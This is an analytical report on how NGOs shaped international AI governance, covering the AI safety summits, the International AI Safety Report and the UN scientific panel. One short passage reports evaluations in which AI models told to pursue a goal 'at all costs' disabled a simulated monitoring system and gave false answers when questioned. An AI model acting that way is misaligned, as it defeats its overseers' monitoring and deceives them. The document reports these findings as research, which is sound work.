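Matt Clifford, a technology investor who helped plan the first summit, expected about 100 guests, split roughly between ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023), he wanted a focused discussion and the venue was small. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists as guests 27 foreign governments, 7 international organisations, 40 companies and industry bodies, and 46 organisations under "academia and civil society".

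The last group was the largest, but most of its members were universities, learned academies and research institutes. It also included a human rights commission created by African governments and the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Only about twenty were NGOs, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. Several of these, including the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for AI Safety, worked mainly on the extreme risks that the British government wanted to discuss. The list included no trade unions. Half of the 40 industry organisations were headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

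At Bletchley Park, ministers, executives, academics and NGOs met in roundtables on the first day. On the second, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held two smaller sessions. *Rishi Sunak to lead talks at first AI safety summit* (The National, 2023) lists the United States, the EU, the UN and a few other governments as participants in the first session, and leading AI companies in the second. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), written a month before the New Delhi summit, says that summit hosts habitually set aside the second day for closed talks between governments and industry, with hardly any NGOs present.

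Before the summit, the British government and its partners, including two academies and two business networks, also arranged 24 meetings around the country's universities, charities and businesses. According to the UK government's (2023) summary, people at these meetings raised bias, disinformation and job losses. But the government had already published five objectives for the summit, and it kept the focus on the most advanced models. One suggestion from the meetings, a shared assessment of the world's evidence on AI risks, closely resembles the scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park. The summary is dated the day before the summit, though, so officials had probably already planned the report when they recorded the suggestion.

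### A letter two days before

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations and experts published an open letter to Sunak. Two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, coordinated it with Britain's trade union federation, the TUC. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their complaint that "communities and workers most affected by AI have been marginalised by the Summit". The signatories wanted governments to deal with algorithms that fire people, unfair decisions on loans, and police surveillance. On 31 October they held their own event, the AI and Society Forum, in London.

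Mozilla and the AI Now Institute, an American research group, supported the critics' letter and were on the summit's guest list. But the letter came too late to change the summit. Britain published the Bletchley Declaration on the opening day, two days after the letter. A minister told the UK Parliament that 28 governments had signed the declaration.

The letter may have had more effect on later summits, since it gave journalists and officials a ready criticism of the British agenda. But Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, also made much the same argument in London on the day the summit opened, and other governments were more likely to listen to her than to a coalition of NGOs.

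### The origin of the Seoul thresholds

The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusion to safety as official themes, according to *AI safety* by the trade association techUK. A week before the summit, the British technology minister met more than 50 senior business representatives at a techUK event to hear what they hoped for from it (techUK, 2024).

The summit's most specific result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each framework would set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable unless the company reduces them. A company might, for example, choose the point at which a model could give an amateur real help in making a biological weapon. If tests showed that a new model had reached that point, the company would have to add safeguards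 that brought the risk back down. If it could not, it would not develop or release the model.

The idea had come from an NGO. In September 2023 the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a small Californian non-profit, proposed "responsible scaling policies", under which a company states in advance which dangerous abilities it can handle with its current precautions, and stops if a model goes beyond them. Anthropic published the first such policy that month and thanked the team for its help. In October the British government included "responsible capability scaling" in a list of safety practices issued just before the Bletchley Park summit, and asked leading companies to publish their own policies. The Alignment Research Center was on the summit's guest list. OpenAI published its version in December, and Google DeepMind followed a few days before the Seoul summit.

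By then the British and South Korean governments were asking companies to promise something that three of the leading ones were already doing. The governments included the idea in the text and persuaded firms that had no such policy to sign. Their drafts are not public, so it is impossible to say who wrote the clause on thresholds. But the earlier steps are on record with dates, and each drew on the one before. This and the wording on the internet's core are among the best-documented cases of an NGO's idea reaching an international text on technology.

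Companies might have promised something similar without the NGO. Anthropic was itself working on the problem, and engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used thresholds to decide when to stop. The NGO therefore probably influenced the form of the promise and its timing, just before governments needed something for their first summit. It was also unusually well placed, because its staff knew how to test AI models, which few officials did, and were on good terms with the companies that would have to make the promise. The trade unions behind the 2023 letter wanted rules on hiring and firing, which companies had less reason to adopt voluntarily, and they got nothing comparable.

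Many NGOs do not consider the commitments a success. Deshmukh and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI Now Institute, argue that voluntary promises can create "the illusion of progress" while companies change nothing, and that these commitments cover only a narrow set of future risks. Each company chooses its own thresholds, and nobody can penalise it for missing one. Several signatories had not published a framework when the Paris summit opened.

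### Paris and public-interest AI

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave NGOs a formal part in preparing it. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that it had a steering committee and working groups that included outsiders. They judge that the groups' impact varied, and add that access to the main summit was restricted.

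One theme of the French summit was public-interest AI, or AI built for social benefit and not mainly for profit. The envoy for that theme, Martin Tisné, came from a philanthropic organisation. The summit launched a foundation to support this work, Current AI, with an initial $400 million from governments, charitable foundations and companies, and Tisné became its chair. Having one of its own people as envoy puts a non-profit in a far stronger position than a seat in a working group does. It also makes the non-profit's influence harder to measure, because Tisné was carrying out French policy and his own organisation's aims at the same time.

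Other NGOs wanted France to go further. Deshmukh and colleagues recount that many argued public-interest AI would fail unless governments also dealt with the market power of the largest companies. They got no firm commitment on competition, and the press mostly remembered President Macron's praise for French AI firms. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, used the summit to attack heavy regulation. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the final statement.

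### 600,000 visitors and a closed day

The New Delhi summit was the first in a developing country and the first that was not by invitation only. NeGD's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) records the Indian government's count of about 600,000 people attending in person between 16 and 21 February, with delegations from over 100 countries. The attendance figure is hard to compare with the 100 people at Bletchley Park because the week included a large public exhibition, so most visitors were not there to discuss rules.

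Hickok and colleagues report that, besides visiting the exhibition, NGOs could take part through working groups, expert groups and officially accredited events in the months before the summit, and through NGO sessions on the main programme. Their own organisations, the Global Network Initiative and a research centre at National Law University Delhi, held a side event for over 400 people from universities, NGOs, companies and governments.

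Civil society had access to the summit only until the leaders' part began. The organisers did not let it in on the fourth day, when Prime Minister Modi spoke to heads of state and company chiefs. Hickok and colleagues saw this as evidence that "the contours of inclusion weren't negotiated; they were granted". NGOs in New Delhi had no rule to cite, whereas accredited NGOs in the UN cybercrime talks could cite a General Assembly resolution if a chair tried to keep them out of a formal session.

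Alanoca and Okolo (2026) also make smaller complaints about the New Delhi summit in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*. The dates clashed with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan. The organisers put the only all-women panel, at which the American scholar Alondra Nelson criticised the exclusion of NGOs, in a distant room in the last session of the last day.

By then, NGOs could in any case no longer influence the declaration. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that EU governments received a revised draft on 10 February, six days before the summit opened, in a document meant only for officials. The final text opens with the same sentence as that draft. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that people expected the declaration on Friday but India released it late on Saturday. Governments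 may have spent the extra day on the wording or on collecting signatures, but neither would have allowed the public sessions to shape the text.

### Corporate capture and the organisers' answer

Alanoca and Okolo also accuse the summit of corporate capture, meaning that companies gained control over a process meant to serve the public. They rely partly on the journalist Karen Hao, who argued in New Delhi that AI companies have taken over words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation". If no critics are present, a government can call its AI sovereign without objection even though a foreign company owns the model, sets the price and keeps officials from inspecting it.

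The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) gives this charge some support. It recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and mentions neither human rights nor AI safety by name. Companies also promised in New Delhi to share evidence on how people use AI at work and to test their systems in more languages. Unlike the Seoul commitments, these promises do not require the companies to hold back any model.

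But the same text would suit several governments. Deshmukh and colleagues quote India's own guidelines, under which regulators should "avoid compliance-heavy regimes", and the Trump administration opposed strict rules too. Photographs of Modi holding hands with American chief executives show that the executives had access to him. To show capture, a critic would also need evidence that companies changed what these governments wanted. An NGO needs the same kind of evidence when it claims influence.

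Human rights groups were dissatisfied with the outcome of the New Delhi summit. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) cites Amnesty International, which said governments and companies had made no concrete commitments to stop harmful practices such as biometric surveillance. India's Internet Freedom Foundation said the event promised "little more than spectacle". A coalition of digital rights groups complained that the summit had not meaningfully taken up grassroots organisations' recommendations on transparency and independent oversight.

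The organisers pointed to the summit's reach. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said Modi wanted to democratise AI and make it accessible to all, and his ministry described the declaration as "a broad-based global consensus", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). This answers the complaint that earlier summits were for a small elite, but does not explain why NGOs had to stay away on the day the leaders met. Security may have been one reason, since so many heads of state attended, but company chiefs were admitted.

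Some participants offer a better defence of the New Delhi summit. Despite their criticism, Hickok and colleagues credit India with creating new openings for NGOs and researchers from poorer countries, and with putting those countries' needs on the official programme. They had themselves benefited as organisers of an accredited event. Casovan (2026), who came from a professional association for privacy and AI governance, writes in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that she found more emphasis on international cooperation than she had expected, and learned how far conditions in developing countries differ from those that have shaped the field. For an Indian or Bangladeshi group that could never have afforded to attend the Paris summit, a week of meetings with officials, funders and other NGOs was worthwhile even though the declaration was already with governments.

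### How many endorsed the declaration

The reported number of endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration ranges from 86 to 91 because the counts are from different dates and some include international organisations as countries. On 21 February, India announced 88 endorsers, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) divides into 86 countries and two organisations. By 24 February, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). That brought the total to 91, made up of 89 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

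The Belgrade embassy's list has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala. Global Government Forum gives "89 countries and the EU", which leaves out the agricultural fund. Casovan's "91 countries" is too high by two.

The United States, China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine all endorsed the declaration, as did Britain, which had refused to endorse the one in Paris. Endorsing it required little of them, because in most sections governments only "take note" of or recognise a voluntary charter or platform. A country could therefore endorse the declaration without planning to use any of these.

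### From safety to action to impact

The subject of the summits changed with the host. Sunak wanted to make Britain the "geographical home" of AI safety, and focused its summit on the risks of the most powerful models. France wanted to attract investment and promote French AI companies as well as public-interest projects. India presented itself as a leader of developing countries and asked how they could get computing power, skills and useful applications. It called its event the AI Impact Summit and organised it around "people, planet and progress".

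The critics of 2023 had asked governments to talk less about remote catastrophes, and by 2026 governments hardly mentioned them. In their letter, the critics had also wanted attention to move to workers' rights, surveillance and the power of large companies, but it moved mostly to investment and the spread of AI. Alanoca and Okolo see New Delhi as continuing the shift at Paris away from both safety and governance and towards national champions.

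NGOs had also disagreed about what the summits should cover. The Future of Life Institute and similar groups wanted them to concentrate on extreme risks, and lost ground after Seoul. The unions and rights groups wanted less focus on those risks. Some NGO could have claimed credit whichever way the agenda moved, so there is good reason to doubt such claims unless a host's officials confirm them. The hosts' own interests explain the changes well enough without NGO influence, though the 2023 campaign may have made it easier for France and India to present a new theme as an improvement.

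Before the New Delhi summit, Deshmukh and colleagues asked whether NGOs should take part at all, since they can win more at home, in arguments over national laws or a local data centre. They answered partly that a summit lets NGOs challenge the official themes in public. Alanoca and Okolo list several events held alongside the summits, including AI Safety Connect and the Global South AI Research Colloquium, that have become regular meeting places for researchers and campaigners whom the official programme leaves out.

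### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates plans to host one in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). In November 2026, between the New Delhi and Geneva summits, a smaller group of countries and companies signed a separate declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

Swiss officials asked for ideas early. The day after Switzerland's president announced the summit, Thomas Schneider, the ambassador who had chaired the Council of Europe's talks on its AI treaty, told an audience in New Delhi that his government had "not yet decided about the focus" and would develop it with everyone (Schneider, *From New Delhi to Geneva*, 2026). A Swiss NGO then helped to run a consultation at the government's invitation (Digital Watch, *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit*,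 2026).

The ICT4Peace Foundation, an NGO that works on technology and conflict, and the conference organiser GenAI Zürich held a roundtable for 42 people on 1 April and collected 55 written submissions. Their report, *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), passes on requests for openness about who sets the agenda and who chooses the guests, for fast-track visas and payments for participants from poorer countries, and for practical tools instead of another declaration. It also proposes work on human rights and the military use of AI. The roundtable was itself invitation-only. People from Amazon's cloud business, Nvidia and Swisscom took part, but nobody from an international human rights group did.

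The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), dated 12 August, gives the summit's theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the CERN physics laboratory, will coordinate the preparations. The event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and the government promises that sponsors will not influence the agenda or the political results. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from BAKOM, the communications office where Schneider works, describes a series of preparatory events and consultations called Road to Geneva, which is open to NGOs as well as governments, companies and researchers.

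The consultation had recommended preparatory events across Switzerland, but this is not a case of influence, because Schneider himself had raised the possibility of "pre- and side-events" in his questions to the participants. "Trust" appears in both the consultation's advice and the official theme, but Swiss officials would very likely have chosen the word anyway. The August announcements omit several proposals that would have required the government to spend money or give up control, namely a travel fund, special visas, criteria for choosing guests and a promise to publish a draft declaration. The two official priorities are prosperity for all and trustworthy use, and they do not include human rights or military AI.

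Money and visas may matter more in Geneva than they did in New Delhi. Hickok and colleagues expect fewer NGOs and academics from poorer countries to attend unless the hosts make a dedicated effort, and Alanoca and Okolo note that Geneva is one of the world's most expensive cities. But in July 2026 Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible, publicly called on behalf of about forty countries for processes in which all groups genuinely take part. He also said that including developing countries would be one of Switzerland's themes for the summit, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

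For now, NGOs can use the Road to Geneva by applying to have an event included in the official programme. C4DT, a research centre at the Lausanne technical university, did this for a conference on AI sovereignty on 10 November (C4DT, *AI Sovereignty*, 2026). Approval puts the event on the calendar and lets the organiser use the summit's name. The government has not explained how conclusions from these events will reach the officials who draft the final text.

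## The International AI Safety Report

About a third of the people who wrote the latest International AI Safety Report work for NGOs, whereas in most of the negotiations described so far NGOs could at best comment on a draft. The report summarises the scientific evidence on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how well safeguards work. Governments at the Bletchley Park summit agreed in November 2023 to support it. Britain, as the host, asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it.

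Bengio's team released an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The team added two shorter updates later in 2025. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit.

### Who has the last word

The chair of the International AI Safety Report makes the final decisions on its scope, writers and wording, under rules set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The rules date from February 2024, when the first edition was being prepared. Governments give advice through an Expert Advisory Panel. For the 2026 edition, 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated one member to the panel.

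If panel members disagree about the content, the chair seeks consensus and decides if there is none. Members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's member published a short dissent to the interim report, calling its tone "excessively negative", according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024).

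The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* shows that the United States had a panel member in July 2025, a lawyer from the Commerce Department. The United States was not among the countries that backed the 2026 edition. Bengio said that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. The report was published without their approval because the rules did not require it.

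NGOs can comment at two stages. Outside specialists, some from NGOs, read early drafts. The panel, senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society then review a combined draft. The writers decide which comments to accept. NGO staff who are also writers can shape the text from the start.

### Writers, advisers and reviewers

Bengio and colleagues list the employers of the 2026 edition's writers and senior advisers. The table sorts these people by type of employer. "Research institute" covers bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute in London and Inria, the French state's computing institute.

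| Employer | Chair and writers | Senior advisers |
|---|---|---|
| University | 15 | 17 |
| Research institute | 4 | 4 |
| NGO | 12 | 3 |
| Government | 1 | 0 |
| Company | 0 | 0 |
| None (independent) | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 24 |

Some of these choices are debatable. Bengio appears under universities, although he also works for LawZero, a non-profit. The NGOs include Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, and Telic Research, a small research group. A press release from the International AI Safety Report lists "over 100 independent experts" as authors, but that figure includes people who only gave advice, some of whom were government officials. In July 2025, more than half of the panel's members worked for governments, state agencies or intergovernmental bodies, and two worked for companies.

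No company employee was a writer, but 18 companies reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So did 30 organisations listed as civil society. These included interface, the Berlin think tank that could not attend the UN's cyber plenary in July 2026, and NASSCOM, which is a trade association for India's technology companies rather than a public-interest group. The list includes no trade union or international human rights group. Another 71 people reviewed parts of the report informally, and the report does not list their employers.

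Five of the 30 civil society organisations also employed one of the writers. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, was one of the reviewing organisations and also had a writer (Scott Singer) and a senior adviser (Jane Munga) on the report. Its website presents the whole of *International AI Safety Report 2026* as research by Singer and Munga (2026), although they were two of many contributors.

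The reviewers' comments are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which ones changed the text. The research the report cites is much easier to trace.

### How non-profit evaluators reached the text

AI companies and outside groups test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or working for long periods without supervision. Three non-profits supplied some of the report's most prominent evidence on these tests.

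The first was METR, the successor to the Californian evaluation team whose idea of safety thresholds reached the Seoul commitments. METR timed skilled people on software tasks, then gave AI models the same tasks. It found that the length of task a model could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Bengio and colleagues use this result in their sections on AI agents, current capabilities and loss of control. They also project that, if the current rate continues, models will complete well-defined software tasks lasting several days by 2030. The best models were often completing day-long tasks by the end of 2026, so even an annual report can quickly become outdated.

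SecureBio, a biosecurity group, helped develop a test of how well people and models solve virology laboratory problems. The report cites the finding that one of OpenAI's models did better than 94 per cent of the experts who took it. Apollo Research, a British evaluation group that began as a non-profit, told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some disabled a simulated monitoring system and made false statements when questioned about it.

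An Apollo employee was one of the writers, and Apollo's head and two SecureBio researchers were informal reviewers. METR does not appear among the writers' employers or the reviewing organisations, but its result is at least as prominent as the others. Having good evidence on a question the writers had to answer seems to have mattered more than having staff on the team.

These three non-profits changed the evidence in the report, though probably not its choice of topics. The report would have covered dangerous capabilities without them, and it also drew on companies' own tests and experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. But without the non-profits, it would probably have lacked a measure of progress as simple as METR's and relied more on companies' assessments of their own products.

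The International AI Safety Report also qualifies the test results. It describes Apollo's examples of deception as relatively simple and confined to laboratories, and says that existing models could not yet cause a loss of control. It adds that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would still have to obtain materials and carry out difficult procedures.

In the report's reference list, an asterisk marks papers by AI companies or by authors who mostly work for them, so that readers can consider commercial interests. NGO research has no such mark, even when a writer of the report cites their own work. For example, a passage on the danger of someone secretly tampering with an AI model cites a paper by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the NGO Forethought, who were both writers of the report. The passage also gives the opposing view, that ordinary security measures will be enough. Experts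 in a small field often have to cite themselves, but an NGO can also have an interest in making its subject look important.

### Why the report makes no recommendations

The 2024 rules require the report to be neutral on policy. Pouget and colleagues explain that neutrality helps a scientific assessment stay credible and out of international politics. It also makes the report easier for governments to support. China and the EU regulate AI very differently, but both can nominate experts to a panel that does not tell them which approach is better.

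The report can still shape norms by setting out which risks governments should treat as established. The 2026 edition says the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented. It describes manipulation by AI as real but not yet widespread, and says experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. A government that wants to ban fake intimate images can cite the report as evidence that the harm exists, and opponents will find it harder to call the problem speculative.

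The International AI Safety Report also frames governments' choice as an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected. This framing weakens the common argument for waiting because the evidence is still incomplete, even though it sounds balanced. In places the report comes close to giving advice. Its section on cyber attacks says that policymakers "must therefore strike a careful balance", and lists supporting open research and adopting safeguards among the things to do.

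Panel members are also expected to promote the findings in their own countries, according to the UK government's list of members. For example, the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page updated in June 2026, summarises the findings and names Australia's panel member and reviewers. Researchers also use the report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites it alongside the preliminary report of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

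The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an agreement among scientists on research priorities for AI safety, builds more directly on the first edition of the report. Bengio helped to plan it, and Sören Mindermann and Stephen Casper, who both worked on the report, helped to coordinate the writing. With so many of the same people involved, it is hard to separate the report's influence from theirs.

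The report had less visible effect on the New Delhi summit. The 2026 edition covered practical approaches that NGOs had helped to develop, including capability tests, danger thresholds and "if-then" commitments like those that companies made in Seoul. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, praised these approaches in a foreword, but the summit declaration that his government released less than three weeks later did not mention AI safety by name.

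Company policies have so far had a clearer influence on the report than the reverse. The 2026 edition describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind use thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards, a practice they began before the first edition came out. It counts 12 companies that published or updated such policies in 2025. By presenting thresholds as a normal part of managing risk, the report may encourage other companies and regulators to expect them.

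### How the climate panel differs

When the UK government announced the 2024 rules, it said that it had drawn on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Scientists write the IPCC's long reports, and representatives of its 195 member states then approve each summary for policymakers line by line. The UK left out this approval step, the IPCC's best-known procedure, so no government approves the AI report's summary.

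Under the International AI Safety Report's existing rules, a government's panel member can only object to a finding, and the chair decides. Under IPCC rules, if the report found that a model gave a novice real help with a biological weapon, a government with a large AI industry could refuse to approve the sentence until the other governments weakened it. NGOs with good evidence therefore have fewer people to persuade under the existing rules.

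The disadvantage is that a government that has only nominated an adviser to the AI report can ignore it after publication, whereas one that has approved every line of a climate summary cannot easily dispute its findings in the next negotiation. Pouget and colleagues credit the IPCC's procedure with helping its findings enter national and international policies, but note that a full cycle takes five to seven years. That would be far too slow for AI. They also note that critics accuse the panel of playing down climate impacts to reach a compromise.

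The UN's biodiversity panel offers a middle course. Governments help set the scope of its assessments and approve the summaries, usually in less detail than at the IPCC. For an annual AI report, governments could approve a few main findings and leave the rest to the scientists. But even this might have let the United States delay the report in 2026.

### Objections to the report

One objection concerns the choice of writers, whom the chair appoints. Most of those from NGOs work for groups that study advanced AI and its risks, and people who chose that work probably worry about those risks more than most. Apart from Concordia AI, the writers' listed employers appear to be in Europe or North America. But the contributors also include well-known critics of exaggerated claims about AI, such as Sayash Kapoor, a writer, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser. The text is also cautious about laboratory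 tests, which suggests that the NGO writers did not decide the content alone.

The choice of topics is harder to defend. Pouget and colleagues noted in 2024 that the report left out facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, which were already affecting many people, because it covered only general-purpose AI. The 2026 edition is narrower still, omitting bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. The unions and rights groups that protested before the Bletchley Park summit would find little in it about algorithms that fire people or help police with surveillance.

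Bengio replies that scientific assessment is most useful where the evidence is least certain, and that the UN panel can cover the wider effects. Some risks in the 2026 edition, such as fraud and effects on jobs, already affect people. This division of labour is reasonable if governments read both reports, but if they read only one, the risks it leaves out may seem less important or less certain than they are.

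The third objection is that the report depends on Britain. Nine of the 14 members of its secretariat work for the UK AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal. The secretariat advises the chair on whom to appoint and coordinates the edits after the panel comments. Bengio has also sat on the British institute's advisory board, according to the UK AISI. Pouget and colleagues say Britain set the rules on its own, while the UK government (2025) says the chair and the panel agreed them.

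These ties give British officials opportunities to influence the report. There is no public evidence that officials have changed a finding, and the chair's final say gives the writers some protection. The government has promised to run the secretariat only until the participating countries agree on a permanent home for it.

In a paper that came from a July 2024 workshop held by Carnegie and an Oxford research centre, Pouget and colleagues recommended that Britain keep the process going until others were ready. They also wanted a narrow annual report on advanced AI alongside a broader UN one. Much of this has since happened, and Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, who co-wrote the paper, helped to write the 2026 edition. But Britain had already asked the secretariat, in its rules of February 2024, to look for ways to continue, so the paper probably only strengthened an existing plan.

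The paper suggested three possible permanent hosts, but the network of national AI safety institutes had an uncertain future, the OECD was somewhat exclusive, and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, lacked secure funding. Britain was still providing the secretariat in 2026. A new host would probably choose the next chair, and if the rules stayed the same, that chair would decide how many writers came from NGOs.

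## The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs a newer group of scientists, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, along with the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual conference where governments and stakeholders discuss the panel's findings. UN members voted on who would sit on the panel, whereas Britain set up the International AI Safety Report and chose its chair. NGOs employ about a third of that report's writers, but only one of the panel's 40 members works mainly for an NGO.

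### One resolution for both bodies

In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, convened a temporary group of experts to advise on international cooperation on AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the group proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue in 2024, and governments promised both in that year's Global Digital Compact. On 26 August 2025 governments adopted the working rules without a vote in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

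Under the resolution, the panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They publish one report a year on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, using existing research, and can add shorter briefs. Their reports should help policymakers without telling them what to do. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Neither body may deal with military AI, including autonomous weapons.

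Chesterman, who was the advisory group's principal researcher, writes that governments in 2024 had "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. The resolution fits that description, since neither body has any power over governments or companies, and UN staff have to support both from existing budgets and voluntary donations.

### What governments changed in the drafts

Spain and Costa Rica led the drafting. Governments disagreed about how much control they should have over the panel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to play a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments agreed much more widely on protecting the panel from large technology companies.

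The table compares an early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), with the 17 July draft and the final resolution.

| Subject | June draft | July draft | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | The UN encourages candidates to disclose them | Candidates must disclose them | Candidates must disclose them |
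| Governments' nominations | The secretary-general considers them along with others | No mention | The secretary-general considers them |
| Limits on membership | None | At most two members from one organisation, and no UN staff | The same, and at most two of one nationality |
| Political result | A chapter on AI in a review of the Global Digital Compact | A negotiated declaration that stakeholders can endorse | Consultations among governments on "common understandings" |

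Nominations by governments were dropped from the July draft and restored in August, which looks like a concession to developing countries. On the day of adoption, the developing countries' delegate said they had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

NGOs that worry about corporate influence benefited from the stricter rule on disclosure. But most governments already wanted to keep technology companies at a distance and would probably have adopted the rule without lobbying.

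*UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university centre, proposed two advisory councils for the panel, one for industry and one for civil society. The civil society council would have given NGOs a permanent channel to the panel, similar to CSISAC, the body through which they advise the OECD. Governments created neither council. The resolution only lets the panel "consult informally with external experts", so its members decide whom to ask.

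NGOs also lost the chance to endorse a UN declaration on AI when governments dropped the idea within six weeks of the July draft. The final text says only that the consultations should take stakeholders' contributions into account.

### Forty members from 2,600 applicants

Guterres ran an open call for candidates from 25 September to 31 October 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the unpaid posts, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. Governments could nominate candidates, whom Guterres had to consider but did not have to accept. He then recommended 40 people to the General Assembly, which made the appointments.

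On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

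The United States objected to the panel itself. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee because of his links with Russian institutions and a state-owned bank. The panel's only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, where he works on AI. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject him separately. Even the United States could not remove a member, whereas a single government can keep an NGO out of the UN's cyber talks.

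Candidates had to declare any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish the declarations, or members to withdraw from subjects in which they have an interest. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, call for both. They point out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and that the UN's climate panel keeps its members' declarations confidential but has a committee to review them. Dignum had served on the advisory group that proposed the AI panel.

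### Where the members come from and who employs them

The table sorts members by the UN regional group of their country of nationality and by the main employer listed in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. The Western group includes North America, Australia, Israel and Turkey.

| Region | University | Company | Public research body | NGO | Not stated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
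| Asia-Pacific | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Eastern Europe | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 26 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 40 |

Some members fit more than one column. Bengio again appears under universities, despite his work for LawZero. The other co-chair, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, appears under companies because she co-founded the news site Rappler. Bilal Mateen of PATH, which works on global health, is the only member listed under NGOs.

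The panel includes employees of Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce, whereas no company employee wrote for the International AI Safety Report. Company researchers know a great deal about advanced AI, but on this panel they also help judge whether companies like their own test models properly, which makes the missing declarations more important.

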